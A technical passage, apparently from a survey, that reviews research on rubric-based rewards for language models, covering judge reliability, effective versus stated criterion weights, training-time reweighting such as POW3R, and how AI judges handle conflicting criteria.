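Meta then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. Over seven rounds, the average difference between expert and model scores on the validation papers went from −4.2 to +2.76. The check used 52 sections from 13 papers, only five of which were validation papers. The result shows that editing a few instructions can reverse the preferences of generated rubrics, which helps people who want to contest them. But Meta assumed that the expert's version is better. Tkachenko and colleagues made a similar assumption about strong and weak models, and neither will hold in every case.

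Only 38 human judgments support Meta's claim to have improved AI writing. In 18 of these, the researchers rated sections for their own papers and preferred the model trained with the new rubrics to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model 19 times. Those margins are large, but both tests compared two AI writers, so they don't show whether people would rate expert writing above AI writing, as the new rubrics do. Nobody outside Meta has tested the method yet.

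In several of these examples, the model's rubric lists everything a full answer might contain, while people also valued restraint, such as a refusal, a question instead of a guess, or a deliberate omission. If this pattern holds more widely, rubrics written by models would give more weight to completeness and less to restraint than those written by people, and the long, alarming fever answer would tend to score higher than the short, calm one. The evidence is still thin, because researchers picked many of the examples to illustrate failures.

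### When a model edits a human rubric

A developer could have people write the rubric and let a model improve the wording. Sharma and colleagues tested this on their own rubrics. One person had written each rubric, a second had reviewed it and a third had made final adjustments. No model suggested criteria, because the researchers worried that people checking a model's draft would anchor on it.

The researchers then had a model expand each criterion with explanations and examples, and measured how well an AI judge's verdicts matched those of human experts. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, fell from 0.760 to 0.564 for reports by Google's research assistant and by about 20 points for the two other assistants. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. Adding only a few short, relevant examples raised the macro-F1 for the Google reports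 from 0.733 to 0.760.

Han and Kim (2026) tried a more careful kind of editing in their preprint *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had five AI judges apply a rubric, then asked one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, to clarify only the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. Claude saw no human ratings. As a control, it also edited as many other criteria in the same way. Han and Kim tested the edited rubrics on news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench and everyday dialogue.

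On the summaries, the edits raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect agreement. The control edits had almost no effect. Agreement with human experts didn't detectably change, with a correlation of 0.501 before the edits and 0.494 after. On the other two datasets, the edits had no effect that met the standards Han and Kim set in advance. The HealthBench test was weak because the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, and those affected 15 percent of the graded items.

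Judges could agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Suppose five judges disagree about whether fever answer A "alarms without grounds". The editing model might change this criterion to "mentions an illness that none of the reported symptoms suggest", and all five could then reach the same verdict. But perhaps the parents had objected to the frightening tone, not the list of illnesses. The judges would then be grading something the parents hadn't meant, and their higher agreement would make the rubric look more reliable.

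Han and Kim found no sign that a model's rewording is harmful in itself. When they told the model to rewrite the whole rubric without adding anything new, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. The damage in *ResearchRubrics* therefore probably came from the added material. However, small changes in a rubric's wording can shift individual verdicts even when benchmark results hold steady, so a stable average doesn't prove that an edit was harmless.

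One limit of the study is that three of its five judges, including the one that edited the criteria, were Claude models, which may interpret an edited criterion in similar ways. Han and Kim also tested only whether they could detect a change in agreement with people, not whether agreement had stayed the same. They recommend using disagreement among judges to find the ambiguous criteria, then consulting a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

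## Whether the stated weights decide the score

Suppose people wrote the fever rubric, the developer published it with the formula, and every parent accepts it, including the 3-point penalty for needless alarm. The penalty can still count for much less than 3 points, because the formula uses the judge's verdicts and the judge may fail to notice the alarm. A criterion's effective weight, or how much it moves the score, depends on the judge as well as the stated weight, and in training also on the other answers in the group.

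### The judge's gain

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, a preprint by Fan, Wu and colleagues, puts a number on the judge's part in this. A criterion's gain is the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it, minus its average score for answers that don't:

$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k = 1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k = 0]$$

Here $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion $k$, and $Y_k$ is 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if not. When the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, a perfect judge has a gain of 1 and a judge that guesses has a gain of 0. On average, meeting the criterion raises the total by $w_k \Delta_k$, so the effective weight is the stated weight times the gain.

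Suppose the judge is always right about the first three lines of the fever rubric, but notices needless alarm in only 30 percent of the answers that contain it (and never reports alarm where there is none). Its gain on the penalty is 0.3, so the penalty has an effective weight of 0.9. Answer A now averages 7.1 points out of 10 and answer B still gets 7, so the ranking has flipped even though the stated weights haven't changed. Any gain below one third on the penalty would have this effect. If the gain were 0.3 on every criterion, all the effective weights would shrink by the same proportion and B would still lead on average, so the problem comes from differences between the gains.

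Such differences seem to be common. Fan and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small model, as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset that records whether each answer truly meets each criterion. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a gain of 0.3 wouldn't be unusual. (Some of this spread is chance, since each gain comes from the answers to a single prompt.)

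Most of their experiments instead use a continuous score, the judge's log-probability of answering "Yes" minus its log-probability of answering "No". Gains then also reflect the judge's confidence. A judge that is right about both commas and tone, but more confident about commas, gives commas more effective weight.

With $K$ equally weighted criteria, the difference between the rewards of two answers splits exactly into three parts:

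$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + E_{ij}$$

$S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ meets, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gain. The first part is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal. The second part comes from differences among the gains, and $E_{ij}$ is the combined deviation of the judge's scores from their usual values. When the criteria have different weights, those weights replace $1/K$.

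In the fever case, it helps to treat the penalty as a 3-point merit for calm that only B earns. A is then 2 points behind B on the stated weights, since A earns 3 for the dose while B earns 3 for calm and 2 for brevity. Multiplying this gap by the average gain of 0.825 gives a first part of 1.65 points in B's favor. The second part is 1.75 points in A's favor, mostly because only B meets the criterion with the low gain. The net difference is 0.1 points in A's favor, which corresponds to A's lead of 0.01.

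Fan and colleagues checked how often the raw scores rank the better answer first, where "better" means only that the answer meets more criteria. Mistral-7B's scores did so in 99.00 percent of pairs when the imbalance favored the better answer and in 86.44 percent when it worked against that answer. The test shows how faithfully the total reflects the rubric, not whether the rubric is good.

### Why equalizing the gains doesn't help

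An obvious fix is to rescale the judge's scores on each criterion so that answers that meet the criterion average 1 and the others average 0. Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which a developer normally wouldn't have. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the scores ranked all the answers correctly. Fan and colleagues built RubricHub-6 from RubricHub prompts, with six answers per prompt and labels from a model.

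| Judge and dataset | Continuous scores | After equalizing | Yes-or-no verdicts | After equalizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 31.41 | 30.70 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 2.30 | 3.01 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 62.83 | 62.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 17.17 | 17.88 |

Equalizing made the rankings from continuous scores worse in all four cases, because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. It barely changed the rankings from yes-or-no verdicts, which do badly throughout because they produce many ties, and ties count as failures. In the fever example, the rescaled penalty is 10 points when the judge detects the alarm and nothing when it doesn't. This returns A's average to the intended 0.5, but the judge still misses the alarm in seven gradings out of ten, and in those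 A still wins with 0.8.

Fan and colleagues' remedy is to cap how far any one criterion can separate two answers. This raised the share of fully correct rankings in all four cases, from 75.30 to 77.22 percent in the first row and from 36.99 to 42.12 percent in the last. They also trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts, three times with capped scores and three times with uncapped ones. On a writing benchmark, it averaged 52.2 after training with capped scores and 45.8 with uncapped ones, compared with 43.3 before training. In the ranking test, though, a better judge helped much more than the cap. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge added about 10 points on PointRubric and 22 on RubricHub-6.

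In another experiment, Fan and colleagues ranked answers by their true totals under PointRubric's official weights, which are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. They then checked whether the judge's scores gave the same order. Although the official weights define the correct order, scoring with them beat equal weights in only four of ten combinations of judge and scoring method. It did worse in four and the same in two, and no difference was as large as 2 points. Weights that a small network had learned from labeled examples beat equal weights in nine of the ten. A developer may therefore have to score with different weights to get the ranking that the stated weights imply.

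### Criteria that every answer meets or fails

Even with a perfect judge, the stated weights wouldn't decide what a model learns. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, compares each answer's score with its group's average. If all the answers meet a criterion, as both fever answers do by naming the urgent signs, they get the same points for it, so the criterion doesn't affect the comparison, whatever its weight. The same is true if they all fail it.

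In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, a Scale AI preprint, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Two models not yet trained on the rubrics answered 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from the team's own dataset of questions about images. Depending on the model and dataset, 17 to 26 percent of the criteria were met by every answer in the group, and another 20 to 33 percent were met by none. Between 45 and 51 percent of the stated weight was on criteria that couldn't affect training.

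Roughly half of the criteria with the highest weights also had no influence, and human-assigned weights were essentially uncorrelated with how much the answers differed. Tyagi and colleagues conclude that a stated weight expresses what should matter in the final answer, not what the model can currently learn.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of a weight. Suppose 16 answers to the parent's question differ only in whether they are brief. After the division, the brief answers get the same signal whether the rubric gives brevity 2 points or 9. The stated weights affect the signal only when the answers in a group differ on at least two criteria.

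The pattern also changes during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), another preprint, reports that when all the answers in a group get the same score, it is almost always because the model now satisfies every criterion. A fixed rubric therefore has less influence as the model improves.

This is not much of a problem for criteria that every answer meets. The model has learned them, and if it starts to forget one, some answers will fail it and the criterion will count again. Criteria that every answer fails are a bigger problem. If no answer ever asks for the child's age, a criterion requiring it has no effect on what the model learns, however many points the rubric gives it.

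### Reweighting during training

The method that Tyagi and colleagues propose, POW3R, uses the human weights for evaluation but adjusts them for training. It works as follows:

- After each pass through the prompts, it calculates how much the answers varied on each criterion. The variation is greatest when half of them meet it.
- It gives each criterion a factor, which rises gradually if the criterion separates the answers more than others in its category (such as accuracy or style) and falls if it separates them less. The factor always stays between 0.67 and 1.5.
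- It multiplies the human weights by these factors, then rescales them so that every category in the rubric counts equally.

Tyagi and colleagues trained three small models on each dataset and graded the results with the original human weights. The table gives the scores, in percent, on the HealthBench conversations they held out.

| Model | Before training | Human weights | Equal categories | POW3R |
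| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons across both datasets. Four of the other six were on outside benchmarks that the training didn't target, and it lost the last two by 0.1 or 0.2 points. In the run that the POW3R paper describes in detail, it reached a given score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a preprint that proposes a competing method, found a smaller advantage. In its tests, POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 points, and the new method beat POW3R by 0.8.

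These results favor POW3R's separation of the two roles. A developer who wants a model to do well by the stated weights can apparently get there faster by training on other weights. But anyone who reads the rubric to learn what the training rewarded will get the wrong numbers. Suppose the dose and brevity are in the same category, every answer gives the dose, and half the answers are brief. Over enough passes, the weight of 3 on the dose falls toward 2 and the weight of 2 on brevity rises toward 3. An answer that then leaves out the dose to save space gains more than it loses. (The factor for the dose would begin to recover once some answers left it out.)

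Giving every category equal weight also changes the human weights considerably. If a rubric has four criteria on visual reasoning worth 4 points each and one on style worth 2, style makes up 11 percent of the total under the human weights and half of it in training. As the table shows, this step alone accounts for part of the improvement. POW3R also uses the judge's verdicts to decide which criteria separate the answers, so Tyagi and colleagues warn that any consistent bias in the verdicts affects the reweighting too.

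Other preprints adjust the weights differently. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight toward the criteria on which the model has the most room to improve, while keeping the total constant, and acknowledges that this can change which answer ranks first. When every answer meets a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) has a model propose finer ones. It keeps up to three that some answers meet and others fail, and divides the original criterion's weight among them to avoid the double counting that splitting a criterion can cause.

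### Do judges take more care over important criteria?

If judges applied the most important criteria most reliably, their errors on other criteria would have a limited effect on the score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, offers some evidence on this. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, graded reports by three AI research assistants. The 931 criteria have weights of 1 (nice to have), 2 (supporting) or 3 (core finding). In the table, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

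| Stated weight | Pairs of verdicts | Raw agreement | Kappa | Kappa for the top-ranked assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 | 0.389 |
| 3 | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 | 0.314 |

The judges agreed least on the minor criteria, but they agreed no better on the core findings, which had a weight of 3, than on the supporting points. For the assistant with the highest scores, kappa was lowest on the core findings. This is partly because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which rises when both judges pass most criteria. Raw agreement on that assistant's core findings was slightly higher than on its minor criteria.

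The two judges also tended to differ in one direction. In 452 of their 600 disagreements, Gemini passed a criterion that Claude failed. Even with the same rubrics and formula, they ranked the three assistants in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions. They disagreed on 27.9 percent of verdicts about criteria that call for critical analysis, compared with 21.5 percent of verdicts overall, so changing judges may change the influence of some kinds of criteria more than others.

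Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge, Gemini-3-Flash, with human graders who had marked student answers to college chemistry questions on 27 criteria. The dataset doesn't include point values, so the researchers worked them out from the students' scores, getting about 1 or 2 points per criterion. Gemini-3-Flash agreed very well with the graders on some criteria and hardly at all on others. On the eight criteria worth 2 points, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.87. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 30 answers, but the results don't suggest that judges do better on criteria worth more points.

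One criterion, worth 1 point for a partial explanation of how potential energy relates to ionization energy, had a kappa of −0.385. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa and gain always have the same sign, so the gain was also negative. In this sample, the judge was less likely to give the point to students who deserved it than to students who didn't. The criterion therefore had an effective weight below zero, despite its stated weight of +1. Perhaps the judge was also giving the point to full explanations, which had a separate criterion worth 2 points. The wording may not have made clear that a student couldn't earn both.

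### Weighting by the judge's confidence

A developer could give less weight to criteria on which the judge is unreliable. In the preprint *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They ask the judge about each criterion six times, rewording the instructions each time without changing their meaning, and take the majority verdict. The less the six verdicts agree, the less certain they assume the judge is.

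To turn this into a weight, they take about 2,000 earlier cases for which they know the right answer and calculate how far the judge's average verdict was from the truth in each. They then calculate how far off the judge would be on the new criterion if its majority verdict were correct. The weight is roughly the share of earlier cases in which the judge was at least that far off. A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. If the six verdicts split four to two, the judge would be off by one third. If it was off by at least that much in 15 percent of the earlier cases, the weight is 0.15.

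Pan and colleagues compared this method with equal weights on five sets of answer pairs, using three judges. It raised accuracy in all 15 cases, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, accuracy rose from 78.0 to 80.2 percent on RubricBench and from 63.3 to 69.8 percent on ResearchQA. When they replaced RubricBench's human-written rubrics with generated ones, the new weights raised the same judge's accuracy only from 50.1 to 51.5 percent, so the method does little for a rubric that has the wrong criteria.

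They also trained two models with the new weights. One, Qwen 3 8B, won 76.5 percent of its Arena-Hard comparisons, compared with 61.9 percent when trained with equal weights. That is a large effect for a change in weighting, and an independent replication would be useful.

A judge's certainty about a criterion doesn't measure how important the criterion is. Pan and colleagues say that checks on format are usually clear-cut, while tone, helpfulness and quality of content are harder to judge. Weighting by certainty therefore tends to favor format over tone, whatever the rubric's writers wanted. (ICW, the method based on pairwise comparisons, has the opposite limitation: it estimates importance but doesn't account for whether the judge can be trusted.) In these experiments the new weights replace equal ones, so importance plays no part. A developer could multiply them by the stated weights,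 but a 3-point criterion with a certainty of 0.15 would then count for less than half a point.

In their own example, an anxious user asks how to handle an interview, and people preferred a warm answer to one that was correct but curt. With five equally weighted criteria, the curt answer wins four to three because the judge mistakenly credits it with an empathetic tone. Giving the tone criterion zero weight would remove that mistake and tie the answers at three criteria each, but it would also remove the consideration that made people prefer the warm answer.

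The weights can also differ between two answers to the same prompt, because the judge may be surer about one than the other. Suppose all four lines of the fever rubric count equally, with the last one phrased as a merit. Answer A meets two of the four and scores 0.50. If the judge splits four to two on whether A is needlessly alarming, that failure gets a weight of only 0.15, and A's score rises to 2/3.15, or 0.63. Answer B stays at 0.75 because the judge is certain about it. A parent who wanted to object to the weight on needless alarm would need to know which answer it applied to.

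The method's mathematical guarantee only limits how often a correct verdict gets a low weight, and it holds only if new cases resemble the earlier ones. Pan and colleagues note that training may strain this condition. The guarantee doesn't ensure that wrong verdicts get low weights. If a judge overlooks a frightening tone under all six instructions, the method treats its wrong verdict as certain and gives it full weight.

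### Publishing effective weights

People who think rubrics make the weighting visible can reasonably reply that developers can measure the gap between stated and effective weights and publish the result. The fever rubric could have a second column showing that the penalty, stated as 3 points, is effectively 0.9. Readers could then object to the judge as well as to the rubric. Nobody could draw up such a table for a reward model trained on preferences, or directly for implicit aggregation.

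Some of this would take little work because the training process already produces the necessary numbers. To show which criteria influenced training, a developer needs to publish only how many answers met each criterion at each stage, along with any factors like those in POW3R.

Measuring the judge's gain is harder, because someone has to determine which answers meet each criterion. Suppose people label 50 answers that alarm without grounds and 50 that don't, and the judge catches 30 percent of the first group and makes no mistakes on the second. The estimated gain is 0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.13. The ranking in the fever example flips at a gain of one third, so even 100 labels for a single criterion wouldn't settle which answer the judge scores higher on average. Most criteria also apply to only one prompt, so the developer would first have to produce enough answers to label.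 For HealthBench, the physicians' existing verdicts are enough to estimate gains only for the consensus criteria.

With less work, the developer could estimate gains for types of criteria, such as dosage, format and tone, and assume that each criterion is typical of its type. That assumption may not hold, since agreement in the chemistry results varied widely even among criteria on the same exam question. The developer would also have to repeat the measurements for each new judge.

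People can dispute the labels. If two parents disagree about whether answer A is needlessly alarming, the judge has one gain measured against the first parent's labels and another against the second's. Anyone who publishes an effective weight would have to state whose labels they used.

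## What judges do when criteria conflict

Publishing effective weights makes sense only if the rubric states weights, and many rubrics don't. The rubrics in *OpenRubrics* have no numbers, and under implicit aggregation a judge may get importance labels but no rule for combining them. Suppose the fever rubric loses its numbers and its last line becomes a merit, "avoids alarm without grounds". Both answers name the urgent signs, only A gives the dose, and only B is brief and calm. This is a conflict, meaning that each answer is better on at least one criterion. The four criteria don't determine which answer is better overall, so whoever picks a winner has to supply a rule for trading them off.

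When people compare answers without a rubric, they decide for themselves how to rank the criteria. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges in court. In their example, a user who feels tired asks for health advice, and the best reply depends on how the annotator ranks accuracy, referring the user to an expert, and reducing anxiety. The annotator's choice doesn't record that ranking. Courts build up precedents slowly and have time to review and correct them, but a deployed model can repeat an annotator's priorities in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues examined two datasets of safety preferences and concluded that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that the priority of one principle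 over another can differ across datasets and annotators.

Writing the principles down doesn't remove discretion. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of training with a constitution, in which the model draws one principle at a time to compare two outputs. This method leaves open what should happen when two principles favor different outputs. Some rubrics have the same gap. The judge in *PublicAgent* (2025), a system for analyzing public data, names a winner on each of four criteria and then an overall winner. Without a rule connecting the two steps, nobody can check whether the overall winner follows from the four results.

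### When a rubric supports a verdict

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, a preprint, propose a test for this. They consider every weighting that the rubric allows, instead of a single one. Let $W$ be the set of allowed weightings, each a list of weights $w$ that add up to 1. For yes-or-no criteria, $x_k$ is 1 if only answer A meets criterion $k$, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are level. A's lead over B is then $w^\top x$, the sum of each weight times its $x_k$, and its range over all allowed weightings is

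$$\left[\min_{w \in W} w^\top x,\ \max_{w \in W} w^\top x\right]$$

The rubric supports a verdict for A only if the whole range is above zero, and for B only if it is all below zero.

In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers walking or the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, of which each answer meets two:

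| Criterion | Answer that meets it | First weighting | Second weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Answer A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. If the rubric allows both weightings, A's lead ranges from −0.40 to 0.40, and the rubric supports neither answer. A judge that still names a winner has added a premise about which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that depends on such a premise without stating it. The term describes only the output, not what happens inside the model.

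If a rubric gives exact weights and a formula, every comparison has a winner or is an exact tie. If it requires only that every criterion count for something, it supports a verdict only when one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, which is called Pareto dominance. Between these extremes, a developer can set limits, for example that no criterion may count more than twice as much as another. Tightening the limits can add verdicts but never reverses one that the rubric already supported.

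### TradeoffBench

To test whether judges respect these limits, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple questions such as which of two numbers is larger. A program checks every answer for correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes two required supporting facts but exceeds the nine-word limit, and the other stays within the limit but leaves out a fact. The set has 1,345 conflicts like this one. The other pairs, in which one answer dominates or the two are level, serve as controls.

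In the main test, the judges saw no questions or answers, only a list showing whether A, B or neither was better on each of five unnamed criteria. The instructions gave the full rule (choose an answer only if it dominates) and prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got every control right, but all six still named winners in some of the conflicts. The last two columns of the table show the results when Pan and colleagues repeated the test with the two answers swapped.

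| Judge | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Same answer in both orders | First-listed answer in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 | 766 |

The highest rate mostly reflects position bias. In 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first, so those verdicts are not evidence about values. All 577 choices that stayed the same when the answer order was swapped went to the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned this majority rule. When the criteria were evenly split, no choice stayed the same after the swap.

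Majority voting gives every criterion the same weight, so splitting a criterion can change the result even in a rubric without numbers. In the fever case, B leads by two criteria to one, but splitting the dose criterion into three would give A the majority.

An order of importance would not have resolved most of these conflicts. If the rubric had made correctness at least as important as completeness, and completeness at least as important as any other criterion, that order would have resolved 496 of the 1,345 conflicts, by Pan and colleagues' count. Even conflicts between correctness and brevity would have remained unresolved, because the order allows the two to be equally important.

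The test measures whether judges obey an instruction they don't normally get. When given a common prompt that asks which answer is better overall and allows ties, the same six models picked a winner in 97 to 100 percent of those 849 conflicts. The prompt allowed this, and it required a single label as output, so the models had no room to explain their choices. Many evaluations work this way, so their verdicts presumably contain many trade-offs that nobody chose.

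Reasoning nearly eliminated the violations. Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible combination of results on five criteria, in both orders and three formats. The models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts with reasoning on, compared with 2,075 (21 percent) with it off. In one of the two errors, the model missed an entry. In the other, it identified a conflict of four criteria to one but still gave the majority's answer. A capable judge can therefore follow a rule for conflicts, but someone still has to provide it.

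### Written answers without a trade-off rule

Pan and colleagues next gave GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, the questions and answers themselves. It judged 200 conflicts in both orders, or 400 presentations, along with 400 controls. When the prompt included the explicit rule, it never named a winner in a conflict. When the prompt didn't say how to trade off the criteria, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, although its own marks on the separate criteria showed a conflict every time. In 220 others, it chose the available answer that the result was underdetermined.

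In 119 of the 176 verdicts, the judge gave no premise that would justify its choice. Of these, 52 gave only the marks and the result, 46 described the criteria without connecting them to the result, and 21 only stated an overall preference. Another 52 verdicts gave a premise, most often that the winner was better on more criteria, and five were ambiguous.

How often the model named a winner depended heavily on the count:

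| Criteria won by each answer | Presentations | Winner named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 to 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 to 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 to 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 to 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 to 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the criteria split unevenly and the model named a winner, it chose the answer that more criteria favored. That is defensible at four to one, since a single criterion would need more than half of the total weight to reverse the result. But correctness may deserve that much weight. Under a majority rule, a wrong answer that is complete, well formatted and short would beat a correct answer that fails on the other four criteria. Pan and colleagues do not object to a majority rule that the judge or the developer declares, since a reader can then reject it.

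The drop from 176 winners to none may not be due to the rule alone, because the output format also changed. The model returned only a verdict when given the explicit rule, but without it the model also marked each criterion and could explain its verdict. A smaller experiment on real chatbot answers allowed the same marks, explanations and abstentions with and without the rule. In 31 presentations, the model reported the same conflict under both instructions. It named a winner in 30 of them without the rule and in none with it, so the rule itself seems to matter.

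The model also stated its premises more often in that experiment. When it had no rule, it reported 37 conflicts, named the winning criterion in 36, and stated a premise in 29 of those 36. The high rate of missing premises on TradeoffBench may therefore be partly due to its artificial questions, which give a judge little to say about why brevity should outweigh a required word.

An explicit rule has no effect on conflicts that the judge misses. For 23 pairs of real answers, four people all agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, and all saw a conflict. Even with the rule, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of its 45 usable judgments on these pairs, because it didn't see the disadvantage that the people saw. For seven of the pairs, people chose opposite overall winners despite agreeing on every criterion, so at least in those cases the criteria left the choice open.

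### The price of a declared trade-off

A developer who wants more verdicts can specify part of the trade-off between criteria. Pan and colleagues estimate the drawback of doing this using HUMAINE, a dataset that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) introduced in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. People compared two models on task performance, communication style, the flow of the interaction, and trust, ethics and safety, and also named an overall winner. Pan and colleagues applied their rules directly to these human judgments, with no model as judge, and counted how often the result contradicted the same person's overall choice.

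Pareto dominance alone decides 78.0 percent of the 30,425 comparisons. The declared trade-off requires each of the four weights to be between 0.2 and 0.4, so no criterion counts more than twice as much as another. Any three criteria together then outweigh the fourth, by at least 0.6 to 0.4. Adding this trade-off raises the share of comparisons decided to 80.5 percent. People disagreed with the result in 3.9 percent of the newly decided comparisons, compared with 0.9 percent of those decided by dominance.

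The paper's figures also make it possible to work out the next step, which is to give all four criteria equal weight and accept every winner that results:

| How the comparison gets its winner | Comparisons | Disagreement with the person's overall choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer dominates | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Added by the limits of 0.2 and 0.4 | 756 | 3.9% |
| Added by equal weights | 2,222 | 13.1% |
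| No winner even with equal weights | 3,715 | |

The percentages exclude cases where the person called the overall result a tie. The fever pair belongs in the third row because two criteria favor B, one favors A, and the fourth is tied. Under the limits, the dose can have a weight of at most 0.4, and brevity and calm then have 0.2 each. A can therefore tie with B but never win, and because a tie is possible, the rubric doesn't support a verdict for B either.

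The limits can also express a particular value. In one variant, Pan and colleagues let the trust, ethics and safety criterion carry up to 0.55 of the weight, so the other three criteria are no longer certain to outweigh it. The rule then abstains on 238 of the 756 added cases. People had disagreed with the majority in 6.2 percent of those (14 of 225, excluding ties), compared with 2.8 percent of the cases the variant still decides. The numbers are small, but some people do seem to treat safety as more than one vote among four. Anyone can see the 0.55 limit and argue for a higher or lower one.

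These rates of disagreement are probably lower than a developer would see in practice. The same person marked the criteria and chose the winner, and may have adjusted one to fit the other, as Sadler says markers do. The paper's audit of another dataset, MultiPref, found far more disagreement when the marks came from other raters.

People who can't set numerical limits on the weights can judge a few conflicts between criteria instead. Pan and colleagues tested this with 80 MultiPref raters, using each rater's choices in up to four earlier conflicts to narrow the allowed weights. For two raters, no fixed set of weights fit all their choices. Across the whole group, narrowing the weights settled 110 more comparisons, but the raters disagreed with 15.1 percent of the new verdicts, excluding ties. Developers can evidently learn less about someone's priorities from a few examples than one might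 hope.

### Abstaining in evaluation and in training

Pan and colleagues recommend that a judge abstain when the rubric doesn't support a verdict and nobody has declared a further premise. This is often practical in evaluation, where a developer can report the undecided share next to the wins and losses, or ask people about the undecided cases. In HUMAINE, 2,222 comparisons can be decided only by equal weights. They make up 8 percent of the winners that equal weights produce, but 54 percent of the contradictions with people's overall choices. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes the related point that when several ratings are reasonable, requiring a rater to pick one captures less information than letting them mark all that are.

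Training usually requires a number for every answer. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) explains that GRPO needs a separate reward for each one, and *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires these rewards to vary whenever the answers in a group differ in quality. The preprint *Open Rubric System* (2026) combines results outside the judge, which makes the rule for combining them easier to inspect, but somebody still has to choose that rule.

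A judge can't abstain by giving two conflicting answers the same score. The preprint *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows why with three computer programs, and the same reasoning applies to the fever case. Suppose the rubric splits the dose into amount and frequency, and a third answer, C, is as long and alarming as A but gives only the amount. A is clearly better than C, while B conflicts with both. If conflicting answers got the same score, A would tie with B and B with C, so A would also tie with C, and the only comparison the rubric settles would be lost.

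Their method, POLPO, avoids this by training on rankings instead of rewards. Three complete rankings put A above C: A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. Training raises the total probability of these three without favoring any of them. Each answer has a score $s$, which measures how much more likely the model is to write it than a fixed reference model is, and the total comes to

$$P(A \text{ above } C) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_C}}$$

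B's score cancels out, so this comparison directly pushes B neither up nor down.

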